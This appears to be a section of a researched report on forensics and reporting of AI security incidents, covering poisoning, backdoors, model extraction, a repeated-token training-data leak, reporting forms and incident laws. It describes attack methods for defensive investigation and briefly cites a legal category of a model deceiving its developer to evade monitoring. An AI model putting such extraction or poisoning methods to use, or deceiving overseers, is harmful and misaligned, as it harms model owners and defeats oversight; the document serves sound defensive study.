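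Bieringer and colleagues warn that finding an input that triggers bad behavior may not show that anyone planted that behavior in the model. A pattern that makes a classifier fail might be a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker trained into the model), or it might exploit the sensitivity that nearly all classifiers have.

#### Tracing a poisoned model to its data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, showed that tracing an attack to its training data can work well under favorable conditions. Their method narrows down the training set in stages:

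1. Group the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. Make the model "unlearn" one group, which takes much less computation than retraining.
3. If the attack still works, treat the group as innocent and discard it.
4. Divide the remaining examples into smaller groups and repeat, until only the data responsible for the attack remain.

The third step is a but-for test applied to data. The researchers tried the method on image and malware classifiers with six kinds of poisoning, three in which the attacker mislabeled the poisoned examples and three in which the labels looked correct. Across all six, precision was above 98.4% and recall above 96.8%. At those levels, if an attacker had planted 1,000 examples, the method would find 968 of them and wrongly flag about 16 clean ones. It also withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it.

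This method requires the complete training set, so the advice firm and the regulator couldn't have used it. The experiments also provide little evidence about large language models, which have far more training data. And identifying the poisoned examples doesn't show how they got into the training set, which the company has to know to prevent another attack.

Later researchers have extended the idea to models that several parties train together. *UTrace* (2024) addresses private collaborative learning. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, study federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Their method starts from one misclassified input and looks for the participants who poisoned the model. They proved that it can separate malicious from honest participants under a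 formal definition of poisoning, and tested it on five standard datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it. Abomakhleb et al. (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, trace poisoned images by clustering their features.

### Telling a copied model from a stolen file

When a rival offers a suspiciously similar model, the owner needs to know whether somebody copied the original through API queries or stole the model file. Better control of passwords and storage can help prevent theft of the file, but it would do nothing against copying through the API.

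If investigators can examine the suspect model, they should compare its weights with the original's. An unmodified stolen file has exactly the same weights. If the thief fine-tuned it, the weights will usually still be close. A neural network trained from scratch on the original's answers will normally have very different weights, and may not have the same number of layers. The comparison is less useful for simple models. Copying a logistic regression model through queries recovers its weights almost exactly, as Tramèr and colleagues showed, so matching weights don't prove that someone took the file.

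Investigators who can only query the suspect model can compare its answers with the original's. A copy that agrees with the original 99% of the time should disagree with it on about ten of 1,000 varied inputs, while an unmodified stolen file should disagree on almost none. But fine-tuning a stolen model also changes some of its answers, so a few disagreements don't show whether the suspect is a copy or a fine-tuned stolen file.

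Logs are therefore often decisive. Three kinds matter most:

- API logs record how many queries each account sent and what they contained. Copying usually leaves a large number of varied queries.
- Storage logs record who opened or downloaded the model file.
- Network logs record large outgoing transfers. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, far more than the answers to ordinary queries.

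The investigator should add up the queries from all accounts before ruling out copying through queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed over 100,000 queries to copy a small neural network from the labels it returned. If all accounts together had sent only 5,000 queries to a similar network, a stolen file would be the more likely explanation. But a copier can buy records of other people's queries, as SenseTime allegedly did with Claude conversations, and those queries appear in the logs as normal use.

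Bieringer and colleagues want incident reports to describe the attacker's steps and say whether the attack exploited the AI or got around ordinary security measures. The AI's owner may need the same evidence in court. According to Legal 500, to prove that a trade secret was stolen by extraction, the owner must show that the copy is substantially derived from the original, which may require new technical methods.

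### Reproducing the cause on a second model

A company may know the cause of an incident but refuse to publish the model or data that would let others check it. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that the company identify the root cause and demonstrate it on an independent, public model with independent data. A trusted third party could confirm that the substitute reproduces the weakness without revealing whose model had it. Their example is a string of text that made a language model repeat sensitive training data. Other developers could then test whether such a string works on their own models.

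A well-studied failure of this kind shows what the check can miss. In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word many times could make it produce unrelated text, including training data it had memorized. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, investigated why such models stop repeating the word.

Language models use attention to combine information from the tokens they have read so far. They give unusually high attention to the first token of a text, which seems to help them write fluently. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, an early layer identifies the first token by its lack of earlier tokens to attend to. A long run of one word can make this layer's check fail, because attention produces a weighted average, and the average of many identical values is the same as a single value. The words before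 the run have less influence as it gets longer. With equal weights, five earlier tokens make up only 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, of the average after 1,000 repetitions. The model then treats each repeated word as the start of a text, and its output goes wrong.

Suppose an investigator had named long repetition as the root cause. Yona and colleagues observed the confusion in versions of Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, so the diagnosis would have passed the check on a second model. The obvious repair, blocking prompts that repeat a word, would still have been incomplete, because the researchers also found groups of different tokens that set off the same mechanism in Llama 2 without any repetition. Reproducing a failure shows that the named condition can be enough to cause it, but not that the condition is necessary or described broadly enough for a repair to work.

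A correct diagnosis can also fail the check. The effect appeared after about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 but took about 4,000 in Llama 3, and some words never produced it in Llama 2. Someone who tried 1,000 repetitions on Llama 3 could have wrongly rejected the diagnosis.

Yona and colleagues had stronger evidence because they intervened in the mechanism. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that responded both to first tokens and to repeated ones, and held their activity at a normal level for every token after the first. In the examples they give, the models then repeated words correctly, and scores on five general benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. Someone with only public API access could not have run this test.

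Their explanation doesn't cover the whole incident. They say it remains unclear how the confusion leads a model to release training data, and they didn't measure how often their new attack succeeds. In one example, the open model Pythia-12b produced a passage about 3D printing after 50 repetitions of "as". The passage resembled a website in the model's training data, but it was a paraphrase, which is weaker evidence of a leak than an exact copy.

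### What the NIST workshop found missing

On May 14, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. It announced the resulting report on November 2 in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the report says that variation in AI outputs makes incidents harder to reproduce, and that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and logins may not capture prompt injection or unauthorized actions by agents.

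Several speakers whose abstracts appear in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) thought that investigators often arrive too late to collect the evidence they need. James Perry of CrowdStrike calls AI infrastructure "often unlogged". Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity says forensic work fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident, which presumably means a record of everything needed to run the system again. Both companies sell security services, so they benefit if customers share this concern. But Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University also found that AI incident reports rely on second-hand accounts and lack information about the systems involved.

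Even when records exist, they may belong to model providers, resellers or cloud companies rather than the affected company, according to ExecutiveGov. It reports that participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to supply evidence, and that another NIST report, from March, found system logs fragmented across distributed infrastructure. Some companies do keep enough records to investigate an incident. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed July's break-in from its logs.

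MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a tension between saving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to study what AI systems should log and may update its guidance, but it has set no deadlines.

### The logs behind the copied image filter

The company that sells the filter has white-box access to its own model but no access to the attacker's copy, so it can't compare the two. Without the API logs, it might not be sure that a copy existed, because the attacker could instead have altered each banned picture little by little, querying the filter after every change until the picture passed.

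Investigators could use the logs to distinguish these explanations. Copying the filter would leave a large number of varied pictures, while a direct search would leave long runs of nearly identical ones. The company should also look for the images that got through. If they first appear in the logs when the attacker posted them on customers' sites, and nothing similar came earlier from any account, the attacker must have prepared them somewhere else, and a copy of the filter would be the best explanation.

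If the company kept no logs, it could still measure the filter's sensitivity and look up which attacks its engineers had tested. It would therefore find good evidence of the fragile design and the missing L2 test but very little about the open API. An investigator could easily conclude from this that the API mattered less. The report should say that the evidence about the API is missing, so that readers don't assume the API was harmless.

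Saving every picture would leave the company with a large collection of banned images, some of which it might have no legal right to keep. It could instead store a perceptual hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that stays similar when two pictures look alike, along with the account, the time and the filter's result. The company could then find runs of nearly identical images without keeping the pictures. An ordinary cryptographic hash wouldn't allow this, because changing one pixel changes the hash completely.

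The company would also need its customers' records to trace any trial images uploaded through their websites, since its own logs would show only the customer's account. The customers may be able to tell which visitor sent an image, but unless their contracts require them to keep and share those records, the company may never find out whether the attacker used that route.

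## How incident reports record causes and who is held responsible

Most people who could learn from an AI security incident read a report of it rather than examine the evidence. The cause recorded in the report depends partly on the form the reporter had to fill in and on what the reporter stood to lose, so different reporters may record different causes for the same incident. Readers may also take any recorded cause as an accusation.

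### A form that dropped its root-cause question

Bieringer and colleagues designed their reporting form after asking twelve experts what it should contain. The February 2025 version has more than 25 questions. One is about the root cause, and its two sample answers, a missing test and an API without query limits, became part of the copied image filter case. The 2026 version has no question about the root cause. Reporters fill in one record for the incident and another for each vulnerability, then link them.

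| What the reporter describes | February 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Why the attack was possible | The root cause, in free text | The vulnerabilities that "likely caused" the incident, as links to separate records |
| The attack | Its type, in the incident report | The method or tool, in the vulnerability record |
| Access | Who could reach the model, its inputs and its data | The same |
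| Defenses | What they were, and whether the attacker got around them | The same |

The new version can record each explanation of the copied image filter. The filter's sensitivity goes in the vulnerability record, and the open API goes under access. A reader could work out from the list of defenses that the company had never trained the filter against L2 changes. Reporters don't have to decide which of these mattered most, so they can describe an incident without assuming it had a single root cause. The change also fits the 2025 version's advice to use as few free-text fields as possible, because fixed answers are easier to analyze.

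The new version has drawbacks too. Only the question about vulnerabilities covers what caused the incident, and a missing test isn't really a vulnerability, because the attacker exploits the filter's weakness rather than the company's ignorance of it. A reporter who thinks the root cause was the decision to skip the test has no obvious place to say so except the comments. The sample answer on access includes clients' ability to query the model through an API but omits how many queries they can send. A reporter who followed it closely would leave out the detail that made the filter so easy to copy.

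### How closely coders agree

Bieringer and colleagues also tested whether different people describe incidents in the same way. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that two coders share by the number of different labels they used between them:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose one coder labels the copied image filter "evasion", "model extraction" and "no query limit", while another chooses "evasion", "model extraction" and "no human check". Together they used four different labels and agreed on two, so the index is 2/4 = 0.5. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

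Agreement between the human coders ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71, about what two people would get by sharing five labels out of seven. Agreement with ChatGPT was about 0.55, or roughly five labels out of nine. Bieringer and colleagues concluded that automatic tagging was of limited use, though a newer model might do better.

An average of 0.71 is respectable for descriptions of complicated events, but it means that only one of the two coders applied more than a quarter of the labels. The index also doesn't correct for chance agreement. If two coders each ticked 80% of a list at random, both would tick about 64% of the labels and at least one would tick about 96%, for a score of 0.64/0.96 ≈ 0.67. Chance matters much less when coders choose a few labels from a long list.

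Coders can also agree on a wrong answer, for example because they read the same mistaken news story. People who agree on the type of attack may still disagree about its root cause. While developing the 2025 version, three of the researchers tagged incidents from existing databases. Their answers were mostly consistent, but they differed over how to classify harm and whether an incident could affect other AI systems. The second disagreement suggests that root causes may also be hard to record consistently, since a root cause is supposed to help predict where similar incidents will happen.

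### What counts of causes can show

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to label causes across many incidents. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures of all kinds, most of which involve no attacker. Outsiders seldom know the exact cause of such a failure, so the coders infer it in steps:

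1. Record what the system was for, such as translation, which the reports nearly always reveal.
2. Look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose. Use them, along with expert knowledge, to infer how this system probably worked.
3. Look up incidents involving similar methods, and infer the likely technical causes.

Coders mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they are less sure but still think it likely.

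Pittaras and McGregor labeled 41 incidents this way, about 12% of the database at the time, and recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. This seems to support the view that incidents have several causes, though some of the extra causes may come from uncertainty about what happened, since a coder who can't decide between two causes may record both.

The coders marked 51.32% of all labels as only "potential". That figure includes labels for a system's purpose and methods, which outsiders can learn more easily than causes. Incidents averaged 1.20 purpose labels and 2.43 method labels. If the coders knew every purpose, they knew only about 39% of the remaining labels, and probably a smaller share of the causes.

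This uncertainty matters when researchers add up causes. Suppose a study finds that biased training data contributed to 12 of the 41 incidents, or 29%, but only six of those labels are "known". The well-supported share is then 15%. The true share could also be higher than 29%, because the same problem may have gone unreported in other incidents. The method can also make a cause look more common than it is, because coders consult earlier labels, and a wrong diagnosis of one translation system makes the same diagnosis seem more likely for the next.

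Researchers also can't compare these counts directly with counts from a dataset that allows only one root cause per incident, like the collection of 253 agent incidents mentioned earlier. Incidents here have nearly four causes each on average, so the percentages of incidents with each cause add up to far more than 100%.

The database has grown to more than 1,500 entries, according to Bieringer and colleagues. It hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify an incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database. The labels therefore can't support a claim such as "most AI security incidents result from poor testing", though they can help an investigator find similar cases and decide which causes to check.

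### What the standard forms record

In March 2026 ETSI published a general form for reporting AI incidents, based on a list of 29 criteria from the OECD. The form has eight mandatory fields and none for a root cause. The closest is a field for how the AI system relates to the incident. The options are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, "overreliance and intentional misuse", human error, and failure to meet a legal obligation. The person filing the report can also write their own answer.

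These options can overlap. A system can be a contributing factor in an incident that also involved human error. One option covers both overreliance and intentional misuse, which are very different problems. For the copied image filter, a reporter could choose that option because the websites trusted the filter too much or because the attacker abused the API. ETSI's written instructions allow several answers, but the accompanying template for software allows only one, so a database that followed the template strictly would keep only one.

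Optional fields cover links to the training data or model and steps for reproducing the incident. Security teams need more, including the type of vulnerability and how easily others could exploit it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, the OECD article on safety and security, suggests either excluding security incidents from the common form or adding fields that apply only to them. It warns against requiring those fields in every report, because detailed questions about an attack could obscure what matters in a robotics accident or a human rights case.

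ETSI has chosen to add a separate security form, listed in its framework as the third part of the specification. Bieringer and colleagues report that ETSI based its standard on their taxonomy. If the security form follows the taxonomy's 2026 version, reporters will name vulnerabilities but won't have to name a root cause.

The International Organization for Standardization and its partner, the IEC, are developing another standard from the OECD's list. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris, who edits the draft, describes 36 data elements in five categories, including "incident analysis", where causes would naturally fit. Garris wants the standard to remain compatible with the OECD's form, so it will probably keep the broad question about the AI system's role. The standard won't settle who has to report an incident or to whom. It is still a working draft, with a target date of October 2027.

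### What the law requires

Legislators may ask whether an AI system caused a harm, which decides whether a company has to report it. They may also ask what made the system fail, and only this second question calls for a root-cause analysis.

| Rule | Event that requires a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a signatory's general-purpose model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
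| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link to a high-risk system | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, as California defines it | 72 hours |

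The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is the only one of these rules that explicitly requires a root-cause analysis. It applies to signatories that develop general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Their first report must describe the chain of events but can omit the root cause. They must send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with the root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

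An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so it can choose its repairs before it has to fully explain the cause. This is reasonable in an emergency, but the company may later be tempted to report whichever cause best fits the repairs it has already made.

The Code's "root cause analysis" is closer to a list of contributing factors. Companies must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This works better for an attack like EchoLeak, in which a malicious email produced a harmful answer, than for model copying, in which each answer the attacker collects may be correct and harmless. Companies don't have to explain why a manager canceled a test, for example, although they could include that as a contributing factor.

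#### Article 73 and its start date

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its high-risk AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should help with silent updates.

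The duty's start date is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives it as August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delays most duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products.

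*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73, which sets the reporting duty, is in another chapter, so its start date seems not to have moved. But the delayed sections include the rules on which systems are high-risk, and without them it is difficult to identify who has to report. In practice, the duty will probably begin to matter in December 2027. The Commission's guidance on it was due by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus.

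#### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* sets out:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
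- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three depend on judging what caused harm. The theft of a model's weights wouldn't trigger the first if it injured nobody. The attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint, and the alleged distillation of Claude, also seem to fall outside the law. When a developer does have to report an incident, SB 53 requires only a short description of it and the reasons it qualifies, not a root-cause analysis.

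New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version would have applied only to much larger disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report.

### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

Reporters who use the 2026 version of Bieringer and colleagues' form have to name vulnerabilities, so their answers depend on what people accept as a vulnerability. In the CVE program, organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign identifiers to flaws, and many software companies do this for their own products. Bieringer and colleagues think AI security incidents will need a similar body to review and label reports.

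A company that judges flaws in its own product has a conflict of interest. If it decides that a flaw is expected behavior, it may never publish an identifier, a severity score or a patch. Outsiders who later report an incident have no official vulnerability to link to it. But companies don't always play flaws down. Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw a higher severity score than the US National Vulnerability Database did.

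Companies also have good reasons to exclude some AI failures. In April 2023, OpenAI opened a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but excluded the content of model responses unless it also affected security. OpenAI argued that such problems aren't separate bugs that developers can fix directly. A database that listed every prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave would be nearly useless, for the same reason that Bieringer and colleagues see little point in recording that a given model is sensitive to altered inputs.

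The CVE program works well for flaws in ordinary code, including code in AI systems. It has also accepted at least one case that depended on a model's behavior, in which exposed spam scores let researchers copy Proofpoint's filter. Some people therefore want to add AI security reports to the CVE program and adapt its format. Bieringer and colleagues reply that the format is too general and makes no allowance for companies that keep their models and data secret. They accept that this could change if regulators required companies to disclose more.

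### Causes and blame

An attacker is to blame for an attack, but naming them as the root cause is rarely useful because a company can't get rid of everyone who might want to attack it. CVE records don't identify attackers, and neither does the form from Bieringer and colleagues, although they think such information would help in the long run. Reports therefore focus on the people who could have prevented the attack. Readers may take this as blaming those people, especially since people tend to see whoever broke a rule as the cause.

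It helps to separate three statements that investigators often combine:

- "The API allowed unlimited queries" describes a condition, and anyone with access to the settings can check it.
- "With a limit, the attacker could not have built a working copy" is a causal claim, which the company could test with a new team of attackers.
- "The company should have set a limit" is a judgment of fault. It needs a standard, such as a contract, a regulation or normal practice in the industry.

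A report can include the description and the causal claim without judging fault.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for air-crash investigations, makes preventing accidents their only purpose and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The EU's rules on AI incidents combine prevention with accountability. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks and accountability as aims of Article 73. The Commission's draft guidance (2025) adds that reporting should make providers, and to some extent users, take responsibility for how their systems work.

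But an emphasis on accountability can make reports less informative. A customer's lawyer could use a detailed account of failed safeguards against the company, so the company has a reason to keep its report vague.

#### How interests shape the answer

After an attack, an AI provider can usually blame misuse, since every attack involves some, and its customer can blame the provider for selling a product that failed. Both may be telling the truth but leaving out their own role. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI listed a flaw in another company's software among the causes, while outside experts criticized how OpenAI had isolated its test environment.

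The AI Act gives both providers and deployers a part in reporting. A deployer, meaning a company that uses a high-risk system, must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, and then the authorities, who may therefore receive two accounts to compare. The Omnibus also puts the EU's AI Office in charge of systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the office will receive some incident reports directly, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One regulator could then examine the model and the system together. This helps least when different companies built the two, even though those companies have the most reason to blame each other.

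Public reports can make reporters' interests easier to see. ETSI's form requires reporters to identify themselves and state their relation to the incident, so a reader can tell whether a claim of "intentional misuse" comes from the developer. Bieringer and colleagues allow anonymous reports, which may encourage employees to be more candid but makes their interests harder to judge.

### Reporting the copied image filter

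The company that sells the filter probably has no duty to report its incident under any of these laws, because it doesn't develop general-purpose or frontier models and a filter for banned images is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. Any report would therefore be voluntary, and the cause listed in it would depend heavily on who wrote it.

The company's lawyers might write that a customer had broken the terms of service. The website operators might write that the filter had missed banned images, without mentioning that they had published the images unchecked. The company's engineers could blame the sales team for the open API, and the sales team could blame the engineers for a filter that was easy to fool. All four accounts would be accurate, but a coder who received only one could record it faithfully and still mislead readers.

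A more useful report would list the conditions together and use Pittaras and McGregor's distinction between "known" and "potential". Suppose the company had saved the attacker's images but kept no API logs.

| Entry | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The filter allows some banned images after slight changes | The company repeated the attack with the saved images | Known |
| Customers could send unlimited queries | API settings | Known |
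| The company had trained the filter only against L-infinity changes | Training records | Known |
| The attacker practiced on a copy of the filter | The images also fool a copy that the company built as a test | Potential |
| A query limit would have prevented the attack | No experiment yet | Potential |

The report should also explain the misunderstanding between the sales team and the engineers about how hard the filter was to copy. Bieringer and colleagues' form has room for this only in the comments, where researchers who count causes could easily miss it. It is still worth including because another company could check whether its own teams had made the same mistake.
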